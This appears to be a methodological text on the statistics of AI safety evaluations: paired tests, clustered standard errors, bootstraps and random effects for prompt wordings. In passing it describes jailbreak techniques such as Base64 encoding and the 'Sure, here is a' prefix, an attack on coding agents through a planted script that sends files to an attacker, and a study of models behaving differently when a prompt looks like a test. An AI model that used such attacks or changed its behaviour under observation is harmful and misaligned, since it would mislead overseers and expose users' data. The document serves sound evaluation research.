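| McNemar | Yes-or-no label under two conditions | The two rates are equal |
| Cochran's Q | Yes-or-no label under three or more conditions | All the rates are equal |
| Sign-flip permutation | Any score under two conditions | Swapping the two results for a request changes nothing but the sign of the difference |
| Paired t | Average or score under two conditions | The mean difference is zero |
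| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Average or score under two conditions | The differences are symmetrical around zero |

Safety researchers usually want to know which of two models gives more unsafe answers on average. The paired t-test is the natural choice for this question when results are averaged over wordings. The sign-flip test is a good check on the t-test when only a few requests have a nonzero difference between the models.

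### A guardrail study with 100 pairs per comparison

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used exact McNemar tests throughout *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of guardrails, which are defences that operators add around a model. The percentages in the title are the shares of a protected system's refusals that came from one filter; the model itself produced the rest. The share was 0% when the harmful request was inside an image that the filter couldn't read, 41–45% when the filter read a disguised request as the attacker had sent it, and 99% when the evaluation code gave the filter the undisguised request.

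No real defence sees the plain request, so the team measured how much access to it inflates results. They tested three defences on two open models with two kinds of disguise, running the same 100 prompts with and without access. For the filter, the attack success rate was 1% with access and between 25% and 48% without it, with p-values below 0.0001 for all four combinations of model and disguise. For ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own draft answer and may rewrite it, the rates with and without access differed by 12 to 36 percentage points, and three of the four differences were significant. For SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the prompt and takes a majority vote, the differences were at most 3 points and none was significant.

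Effects of 20 or 40 points are easy to detect with 100 pairs, but smaller ones are harder to detect. Against one kind of disguise, and without access to the plain request, the filter lowered one model's attack success rate from 57% to 48%, which was not a significant change. A net change of 9 prompts gives an exact p-value of 0.049 if 13 prompts became safe and 4 became unsafe, and 0.064 if the counts were 14 and 5. At least five prompts must therefore have been safe without the filter and unsafe with it. A filter that can only block prompts shouldn't cause that, so the likely explanation is variation between runs of the model or the judge.

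The most striking result is for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where ECSO appeared to cut the attack success rate by 63 points with access to the plain request but by only 3 points without it. Zhang and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for the smaller figure by resampling the paired prompts, and it runs from a 13-point reduction to a 7-point increase. They describe such results as uninformative about the direction of the effect. The data rule out a benefit anywhere near 63 points without access, but they don't rule out one that a company might well pay for.

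Pairing by prompt also removes only the chance variation that comes from the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of their measurements on different days, attack success rates changed by up to 10 points, with a median change of 2. The figures of 63 and 3 came from different days, so the team collected both conditions again in a single campaign for four combinations of model and disguise. Access still inflated the benefit by 23 to 49 points.

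### What an unpaired test costs

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) aimed to bring significance tests to research on attack success rates, where they found statistical analysis of any kind in only four of 40 papers. They sent 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection, to seven open models, switching three elements on and off: a system message telling the model to behave well, an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is a", and an attack such as encoding the request in Base64. A judge model scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and the team compared configurations with the Mann-Whitney test.

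That test pools the scores from two groups, ranks them, and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It assumes that the groups are independent. The analysis treated each scored response as a separate unit, with 520 per configuration. But both configurations used the same 520 prompts, so the data were 520 pairs.

Ignoring the pairing makes the test too conservative when the scores are positively correlated. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.4 times too large, which lowers the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6% but makes the test miss more real differences. Most of the p-values in the study are so small that this hardly matters, and the study's main finding, that modest changes to a prompt can shift attack success a great deal, still holds.

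In one non-significant result, a version of the Zephyr model under the Base64 attack had an attack success rate of 11.7% with the system message (61 prompts) and 10.4% without it (54 prompts), and the Mann-Whitney p-value was 0.95. An exact McNemar test on those counts could give a p-value anywhere from about 0.6, if the two configurations never failed on the same prompt, to 0.02, if all 54 prompts were among the 61. A reader can't tell from the two rates and the Mann-Whitney p-value alone whether the system message made no difference to this model or a small but consistent one.

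The Mann-Whitney test also compares whole distributions of scores, while the tables report attack success rates, which count scores of 3 and above as unsafe. For Llama 2 under the same attack, the rates were 22.1% with the system message and 31.2% without it. The published p-value is 0.01. McNemar's test on the rates would give a p-value of at most 0.006, regardless of how many prompts failed both with and without the system message.

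In an appendix, Machado and colleagues repeat the analysis with McNemar's test and a different judge, Llama Guard, which labels responses only as safe or unsafe. The comparison for Zephyr then becomes significant, with a p-value of 0.0001. Because both the judge and the test changed, this result can't be attributed to the paired test alone. For another model, Mistral-7b-anthropic, the p-value rose from 0.00007 to 0.82 after the same changes. A sign-flip test on the original 1-to-5 scores would have kept the judge, the scale and the pairing.

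## Correlated wordings: clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

McNemar's test on all 1,000 prompts gave a p-value of 0.0003. The paired standard error of 1.09 points leads to the same conclusion, since it puts the 4-point gap 3.7 standard errors from zero. Both calculations count every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But if A helps with a phishing request in its original wording and B refuses, the same split will probably recur when someone paraphrases the request, so the paraphrase provides less information about the two models than a new request would.

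If the five wordings were exact copies, and each model always answered the same text the same way, the 1,000 results would contain only 200 independent results. The ordinary formula would still divide by the square root of 1,000, so its standard error would be less than half the correct one. Real wordings fall between exact copies and unrelated requests.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

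Let $d_{ij}$ be the paired difference (1, −1 or 0, as before) on wording $j$ of request $i$. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between the differences for two wordings of the same request. It is 0 if the wordings behave like unrelated requests and 1 if they always give the same difference.

Suppose each request has $m$ wordings and each difference has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus all the covariances. For one request there are $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of the request's average is

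$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d_i) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

Averaging over $n$ independent requests divides this variance by $n$. Without the correlation, the variance would be $\sigma^2/(nm)$, the ordinary formula for $nm$ prompts. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The correlation multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect, and the effective number of independent prompts is $nm$ divided by the design effect.

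For A and B, $m$ is 5 and the result depends heavily on $\rho$:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Standard error (points) | Equivalent independent prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.09 | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.54 | 500 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.88 | 333 | 0.034 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.18 | 250 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.43 | 200 | 0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the gap is 0.3 to 7.7 points, compared with 1.9 to 6.1 for the naive interval. The evidence that A is less safe is now moderate instead of very strong, and is about as strong as the evidence from the original wording alone.

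Adding more wordings of the same requests can't fix this. With a correlation of 0.5, going from five wordings to 20 would quadruple the cost of the study but raise the equivalent number of independent prompts only from 333 to 381. That number can't exceed $n/\rho$, which is 400 here, unless the study adds new requests.

Measured correlations vary widely, so there is no reason to assume a value of 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.90. The design effect is about 40, which widens the confidence interval for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same mathematics template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the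 same code repository. Even 0.04 matters in a large cluster, since 40 tasks from one repository would have a design effect of about 2.5. The correlation also differs between models on the same benchmark, so a safety study should estimate it from its own results.

A paired comparison of two models should use the correlation within the differences between their labels, not the correlation within each model's labels. A request that both models fail in all five wordings raises the correlation within each model's labels but contributes only zeros to the differences. Clustering therefore adds more uncertainty to a single model's rate than to a paired comparison, unless the models differ from each other in ways that depend on the request. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had 2,400 answers in groups of 20 per prompt. With a correlation of 0.258, the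 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones for comparing different sets of prompts. But every model had answered every prompt, so according to the study, applying this design effect to comparisons between models would correct in the wrong direction.

*DiagnosticIQ* concludes from the widened intervals that three leading models within a point of each other cannot be distinguished. That doesn't follow, because the models answered the same questions. Its rule-level tests are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion, since they found no significant difference within any of the four closest pairs of top models.

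### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error accounts for the correlation without estimating $\rho$ as a separate step. Miller gives a version for one model's average score. With $N$ prompts in total and $s_{ij}$ for the score on wording $j$ of request $i$, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}(s_{ij}-\bar s)(s_{ik}-\bar s)}$$

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The second term includes, for every pair of wordings of the same request, the product of their distances from the overall average. If both wordings in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

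For a comparison, Miller applies the same idea to the differences. The formula is simpler if we first add up the deviations within each request:

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j (d_{ij}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

To use it we need to know how the 120 disagreements between A and B are spread over the requests. Suppose the pattern is this:

| Number of requests | Disagreements | Sum of differences per request |
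|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only A unsafe, in all five wordings | 5 |
| 40 | Only A unsafe, in one wording | 1 |
| 4 | Only B unsafe, in all five wordings | −5 |
| 20 | Only B unsafe, in one wording | −1 |
| 128 | None | 0 |

The average difference is 0.04 per prompt, or 0.2 per request. Subtracting 0.2 from each request's summed difference, squaring the results, and adding them over the 200 requests gives 352. The square root is 18.8, and dividing by the 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.0188, or 1.88 percentage points. The intraclass correlation of the differences is 0.49.

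The twelve requests on which the models disagreed in every wording account for 83% of the 352. Dropping one of the eight that count against A would lower the gap from 4.0 to 3.5 points. Reporting only "1,000 prompts" would hide how much the result depends on these twelve requests.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was only 1.10. MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, is the most like a safety study with several wordings. Its ratio was 1.88, a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem. These ratios are for single models' scores, so they don't apply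 directly to paired differences.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, set out the method's assumptions. Results within a cluster may be correlated in any pattern, so it doesn't matter if the original wording resembles the paraphrase more than the Chinese translation. Results in different clusters must be uncorrelated. The analyst also has to know which results belong to the same cluster, because no formula can determine this.

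### Averaging within each request

When every request has the same number of wordings, a paired t-test on the 200 request averages is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. For A and B, the averages are 1 for eight requests, 0.2 for 40, −1 for four, −0.2 for 20 and 0 for the rest. The t-test gives a standard error of 1.88 points and a p-value of 0.035. It differs from Miller's formula only in dividing by 199 instead of 200 at one step and using the t distribution.

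The two methods are no longer equivalent when requests have different numbers of wordings. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), which studies refusals of harmless requests, generates five paraphrases of each seed request and requires them to meet conditions such as a limit on overlap with the original. If a study discards paraphrases that fail such checks, some requests may keep five wordings and others only two. Averaging within requests gives each request equal weight, while averaging over all prompts gives more weight to requests with more surviving wordings, so the two methods estimate slightly different quantities. Equal weighting is usually easier to defend, since the number of paraphrases that pass a filter doesn't depend on the request's importance.

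Neither method helps with model C if it gives no unsafe answers in any wording, because the clustered standard error is then zero. Counting requests still gives a valid upper limit. With 0 of 200 requests drawing an unsafe answer, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 1.8% for the share of requests that draw one in at least one of the five wordings. The average unsafe rate over the wordings can't be higher than that share, so the same limit applies to it. The limit was also 1.8% with the original wording alone, but it now covers all five wordings.

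### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. For requests in several wordings, it works like this:

1. Put each request's results together in one bundle: five wordings, two models, ten labels.
2. Draw 200 bundles at random from the 200, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some requests will appear two or three times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
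3. Calculate the gap between A and B on the drawn bundles.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gaps and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

For the pattern above, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.7 points, almost identical to the one from the clustered standard error.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* follows this procedure with 200 prompts and 5,000 resamples, keeping all the models' responses to a prompt together. To get a p-value, it doubles the share of resampled differences at or below zero or the share at or above zero, whichever is smaller. With 5,000 resamples, these p-values come in steps of 0.0004, so the study reports very small ones as "less than 0.001" and never as zero. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models' ability to recognise social engineering during a conversation, resamples 20 families of scenarios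 with all their variants. It uses the same draws for every model, which keeps the comparisons paired.

The common mistake is to draw single prompts instead of whole requests. The resampled data sets then vary as if the 1,000 prompts were unrelated. For A and B, this gives the naive interval of 1.9 to 6.1 points again, and running 10,000 repetitions does not correct it. Drawing A's and B's results separately is a different mistake, which discards the pairing.

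How much the mistake matters depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models by their research proposals, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made its intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the differences between the four models were large enough that their ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### When the bootstrap is worth the trouble

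Miller advises against the bootstrap except for complicated sampling schemes and estimates. It is unnecessary for the gap between A and B, because one line of arithmetic gives the same interval and is easy to check.

Other quantities have no convenient formula for the standard error. The ratio of two unsafe rates (1.5 for A and B) needs an approximation that the bootstrap avoids, and a worst-wording rate raises other difficulties. *What Proves You Wrong* needed the bootstrap because its scores come from a model fitted to wins and losses, and it refits that model on every resample. The bootstrap also makes it easy to count how often a ranking changes across resamples.

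When events are rare, a ratio can be undefined in some resamples. *Beyond Detection* reports some rates only for conversations that meet a condition, and a resample may contain no such conversation. The study drops those resamples for that measure. This is reasonable if it drops a handful out of 10,000, but if it dropped half, the interval would reflect only the resamples that happened to include a qualifying conversation.

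### Too few clusters

Clustered methods estimate how much requests vary by comparing the requests in the test. When the test has only a few requests, the confidence intervals are usually too narrow because the estimate is based on so few comparisons.

Qiu measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. A small open model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool.

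| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. Resampling whole templates corrected most of this mismatch with 20 templates but not with ten. In a similar test with 40 programming tasks, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and zero with one, because every draw from a single cluster returns the same data.

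MacKinnon and colleagues say that no fixed number of clusters is always enough. In favourable cases 20 clusters can give fairly reliable tests, and in unfavourable ones 200 can be too few, mainly because the clusters are unequal. In one simulation they cite, a single cluster contained half of the data, and a nominal 5% test produced false positives nearly 50% of the time with 201 clusters. Safety studies that use five wordings of every request avoid this particular problem, but a study that pools 200 one-off requests with a single request in 500 wordings would not.

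The corrections they recommend are easier than their names suggest when every request has the same number of wordings:

- The t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters replaces the bell curve. With 20 clusters, the interval extends 2.09 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, and with five it extends 2.78.
- The cluster jackknife recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and builds the standard error from how much the result moves. For a plain average over equal clusters, it reduces to the standard error of the t-test on request averages.
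- The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all the clusters and randomly reverses the sign of each cluster's deviations from the null hypothesis. For a paired gap, this amounts to the sign-flip test on request averages.

A regression with unequal clusters needs the full versions, which MacKinnon and colleagues find more reliable than the usual clustered standard error.

When harmful responses are rare, a large-sample test and a cluster bootstrap can give very different p-values. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the difference to a few resamples that contained almost no harmful responses, which made their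 standard errors unstable, and treats 0.025 as its main result.

That explanation is plausible. The effect kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples, which by the doubling rule above gives a p-value of about 0.01. But three defensible calculations on the same data have now given p-values of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.18. With 20 items and rare failures, we don't know very well how strong the evidence is.

Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model for small clustered tests. It gives each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and estimates the amount of scatter together with the rates. In their simulations it was the only method with accurate coverage at all sample sizes, and intervals from clustered standard errors were too narrow on small tests. However, the simulated data came from the same model that the analysis assumed, so the method's coverage may be less accurate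 on real tests.

Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other requests, then widening the ordinary interval by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt scores, this brought coverage on the concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%. The mathematics estimates were much less reliable when the earlier data had fewer than about 15 source questions.

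### Templates shared across requests

So far each wording has belonged to one request. In many studies the wordings are templates, such as "write a story in which a character explains..." or a translation into Chinese, and the researchers apply the same five to every request. Two results can then be correlated because they share a request or because they share a template. If the storytelling template causes errors in A but not in B, it will do so on many of the 200 requests, and clustering by request does not account for the resulting correlation.

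The usual way to describe such data is a grid, with a row for each of $I$ requests and a column for each of $J$ templates. If requests, templates and individual cells each add their own independent variation to the gap, the variance of its average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{IJ}$$

The template term shrinks only as the number of templates grows. Suppose the gap between A and B varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 3 points. Five templates then contribute $3/\sqrt5$, or 1.3 points, to the standard error, however many requests there are. Combining this with the 1.88 points from the requests gives a standard error of 2.3 points, and the p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.08.

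For each resample, a two-way bootstrap separately draws 200 requests and five templates, both with replacement. A cell whose request is drawn twice and whose template is drawn three times counts six times. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) introduced that name and showed that the method remains reasonable for very unbalanced data.

Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, compare two-way resampling with resampling single cells. In a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, single-cell resampling gives the variation between films a weight of about 1, when the correct weight is 56,200. Two-way resampling overstates the variance, usually slightly and at most about threefold, which is the safer direction for an error. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling scheme in a very broad class gives an unbiased variance estimate for such grids.

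Standard errors can also be clustered by both request and template. MacKinnon and colleagues add the variance clustered by request to the variance clustered by template, then subtract the variance calculated with each cell as its own cluster, because the first two both include it. The result can occasionally be negative. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) offers a more elaborate resampling method that adapts to the strength of the clustering.

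All of these methods become less reliable with only five templates. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the two-way bootstrap is accurate in large samples, but the column half of the procedure here resamples only five clusters. The standard error needs a template term only if the conclusion is about templates in general; for a conclusion about these five, clustering by request is enough.

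### Choosing the cluster

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software. The agents worked in code repositories where the researchers had planted a script that sends a file to an attacker. The main experiment tested every combination of four tasks, four styles of wording and three sets of extra instructions in 20 repositories, with two placements of the script in each. Of the 1,920 runs, 1,917 produced a usable result.

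Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the baseline wording and 20.5% with a terse, underspecified one. In a regression that controlled for the task and the extra instructions, the odds of a successful attack with the terse wording were 0.71 times the odds with the baseline (interval 0.51 to 0.98, p = 0.036). A chi-square test across all four styles gave p = 0.048.

The regression used standard errors that are robust to unequal variance. They allow some runs to be more predictable than others, but they still assume that the runs are independent. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the clustered formula reduces to this type of standard error when every run is its own cluster. Independence is doubtful here because each repository appears in about 96 runs, with the same code, tests and build system. The chi-square test also assumes independence.

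One could cluster the runs by repository and placement, by repository and task, or by repository alone. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, clustering too finely generally produces far too many false positives, and the problem gets worse as each true cluster gains more data. Clustering too coarsely loses some precision and can also produce false positives if few clusters remain. The repository is the natural choice here because the researchers selected repositories to represent software projects in general, and nothing suggests that two tasks in the same project are unrelated.

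Clustering by repository wouldn't necessarily enlarge the standard error. Every repository appears with every style, so a repository that is easy to attack raises the success rate for all styles, and its effect largely cancels out when styles are compared. The standard error would grow if a terse wording raised the success rate in some repositories and lowered it in others. The p-value is 0.036, and a standard error 7% larger would push it above 0.05. Even with the standard error unchanged, using the t distribution for 20 clusters raises the p-value to about 0.05. Zhu and colleagues had also picked the three non-baseline styles because they stood out in a preliminary experiment on part of the same benchmark, which favours small p-values whatever the clustering.

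Their main finding is much better supported. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests and in 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Even in the extreme case where all 24 runs of a task in a repository always had the same outcome, leaving only 20 independent results per task, the difference would still be 2.9 standard errors from zero.

Some groupings don't require clustering. Qiu tried treating combinations of subject and difficulty in a mathematics benchmark as clusters. When the mix of combinations changed from test to test, ordinary intervals had only 58% coverage, which the design effect seemed to explain. Coverage was 99% when the mix stayed the same, so no correction was needed. By the same logic, a safety benchmark with ten requests for each of 44 fixed topics doesn't need clustering by topic if the conclusion is only about those topics. But requests generated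 by varying a single original belong in one cluster, even if the benchmark lists them separately.

A simple analysis of the terse wording would subtract each repository's attack success rate with the baseline from its rate with the terse wording, then run a sign-flip test on the 20 differences.

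## Whether conclusions extend to new wordings

Clustering by request gave a standard error of 1.88 points for the gap between A and B. That standard error is suitable for a conclusion about the five wordings in the study, but most readers will take the conclusion to cover harmful requests however people phrase them. The results support that broader conclusion only if the gap doesn't depend too much on the wording. Suppose the researchers applied the same five templates to every request, and A's unsafe rate exceeded B's by 5.0 points in the original wording, as before, and by 7.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 2.5 points in the other four, so that the average gap was still 4 points.

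### Three claims about one gap

"A is less safe than B" can refer to the 1,000 prompts in the study, to new requests in the same five wordings, or to new requests in new wordings. The best estimate of the difference is 4 points in each case. The standard error differs because it describes how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the study, and each claim implies a different kind of repeat.

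| A is less safe than B on... | A repeat would change | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | Responses and labels | 0 to 1.09 | 1.9 to 6.1 at the widest |
| New requests, same five wordings | Requests as well | 1.88 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| New requests, new wordings | Requests and wordings as well | 2.08 | −0.1 to 8.1 |

If the models and the judge always gave the same output for the same input, a rerun on the 1,000 prompts would again show A giving 40 more unsafe answers than B, so there would be no uncertainty about the difference on those prompts. If responses vary, the standard error is above zero, but it should be below the naive 1.09 points, because the naive formula also treats lasting differences between prompts as chance. We can't tell where in that range it lies from one response per prompt.

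### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1960s, when the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman complained that many studies of language had little point if their conclusions held only for the words used. Herbert Clark made the case at length in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers might show 40 people the same ten nouns and ten verbs and compare reaction times. They treated the people as a random factor, meaning that a repeat of the study would draw a new sample, and the words as a fixed factor, meaning that a repeat would use the same ones. Yet they drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

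*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarizes Clark's objection that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do. If two of the ten nouns in an experiment happen to be unusually easy, every participant will respond to them faster, and adding participants will only make this chance difference look more certain.

Psychologists can test an effect across participants by averaging over words, or across words by averaging over participants. Many came to accept a result as general if both tests were significant. With requests in place of participants and wordings in place of words, the difference between A and B passes both tests. A t-test on the 200 request averages gives a p-value of 0.035, and one on the five wording gaps gives 0.028. But each test leaves out the variation that the other measures, and Barr and colleagues found that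 requiring both still produces too many false positives when effects vary across participants and items. Either test alone can produce many more. In extreme cases simulated in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976), the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

Clark's remedy was a statistic that combines the two tests. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the squares of the two t statistics, then

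$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

For A and B, $F_1$ is 4.5 and $F_2$ is 11.4, so min F′ is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.08. Min F′ is somewhat too conservative, because both tests include the leftover variation of individual prompts, so combining them counts it twice.

The same problem has since turned up in other fields. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) discusses experiments that use a few photographs to represent a whole group of people. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, looked at 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 of them should have treated their stimuli as random. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants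 and 16 stimuli. Safety studies tend to resemble the second design because they have hundreds of requests and only a handful of wordings.

In *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni (2020) argues that psychologists routinely make sweeping verbal claims that have little connection to the quantities they have estimated. His criterion for a random factor, quoted in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, is that it can change between replications without "meaningfully altering the research question". Paraphrasing a prompt would usually meet this criterion, but switching it from Chinese to another language would not in a study of whether models are less safe in Chinese.

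### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this question for AI tests in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). In the report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. When they tested 22 models on three benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the choice of questions. NIST's announcement of the report points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

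The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy if the questions are independent, but it is too large for benchmark accuracy, by an amount that depends on the questions. For example, models in the study averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On problems about reading simple tables, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. If both sets had the same number of questions and each question were answered once, the ordinary formula would give them the same standard error, but rerunning the same questions would change the score more on the logic problems.

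Keller and colleagues focus on questions, but a "similar" question could be a new request, an old request in new words, or both. Researchers who test several wordings need to state which they mean, because this determines whether the standard error needs another term.

### Dividing the variance into three parts

Write the difference between A and B on request $i$ in wording $j$ as

$$d_{ij} = \delta + R_i + T_j + E_{ij}$$

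Here $\delta$ is the true average gap, $R_i$ is how far request $i$ shifts it, and $T_j$ is how far wording $j$ shifts it. The remainder $E_{ij}$ covers the effect of the particular combination of request and wording, plus the randomness of single responses and labels. With $I$ requests and $J$ wordings, the variance of the observed average gap is $\sigma_R^2/I + \sigma_T^2/J + \sigma_E^2/(IJ)$, the same sum as for grids of templates.

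If a repeat would keep the same five wordings, the $T_j$ don't change and the middle term drops out, leaving the squared standard error from clustering by request, 1.88². A claim about new wordings needs all three terms.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation of the gap (points) | Number averaged over | Contribution to the variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 24 | 200 | 2.9 |
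| Wordings | 2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | 24 | 1,000 | 0.6 |

The total is 4.3, and its square root is 2.08 points, as shown in the earlier table. The p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.054, or to about 0.06 using a t distribution to account for the small number of wordings.

The standard deviation of 2 points between wordings comes from the five gaps, which have a variance of 7.0. The gaps would differ somewhat even if the true gap were the same in every wording, because each comes from only 200 requests. This noise accounts for about 3.0 of the variance. Subtracting it leaves 4.0, and the square root of that is 2 points. A mixed-effects model estimates all three parts in one step.

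Wording accounts for about 0.3% of the variance in the differences on single prompts but 18% of the variance of the average gap, because the study averages over 200 requests and only five wordings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports a similar imbalance for single models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording for 0.5%. With 200 questions in one wording, the question term falls to 43.4/200, or about 0.2, while the wording term stays at 0.5. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored such variation missed the true value more often as the number of items grew.

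For A and B, unlimited requests would remove the first and last terms but leave $2/\sqrt5$, so the standard error could not fall below 0.89 points. With a t distribution for five wordings, a gap under 2.5 points could not be significant no matter how many requests the researchers added.

The wording term in a comparison depends on how much the gap between the models' unsafe rates changes across wordings, which can be less than either model's own rate changes. If a paraphrase raises both rates by 6 points, the gap stays the same. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The 34 models they tested scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking remained relatively stable. The questions tested knowledge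 and reasoning, so safety rankings may not be as stable, especially if developers have trained their models against different kinds of attack.

### How little five wordings reveal

The estimated standard deviation of 2 points is very uncertain. If the true gaps in different wordings follow a bell curve, the five observed gaps are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from zero to about 7.4 points, which would put the standard error anywhere from 1.88 to 3.8. Messing found that nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when a factor had very few levels, such as three wordings. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the estimated variances, brought coverage back to 95%.

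*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had the same difficulty with factors other than wording. It compared six models on four benchmarks in four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work), and treated the benchmarks and scaffolds as random. It estimated a generalizability coefficient, which is near 1 if the differences between models would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks and near 0 if they would not. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be fairly dependable or there could be no lasting differences between the models. The study projected a coefficient of only 0.51 for a design with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks.

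### A sample of what?

Treating the wordings as random assumes that they are a sample from some population, and in most safety studies it is hard to say which one. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, did not draw their five wordings from a list of all ways to phrase a request, and it is unclear how often such a draw would produce a Chinese translation. When researchers choose wordings for variety, the estimated variation depends partly on how different they made them. When a language model writes the wordings, they may be too similar. Messing used wordings written by Claude, so he treats his estimate of sensitivity to wording as a lower bound.

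The same objection applies to requests, but 200 requests give a much better idea of how much requests vary than five wordings give of how much wordings vary.

Researchers can meet the objection by defining the population of wordings themselves. They specify a generator, such as a particular model with a fixed instruction and a rule for rejecting bad paraphrases, and draw wordings from it at random. The standard error for new wordings then has a clear meaning, but it applies only to wordings that this generator would produce.

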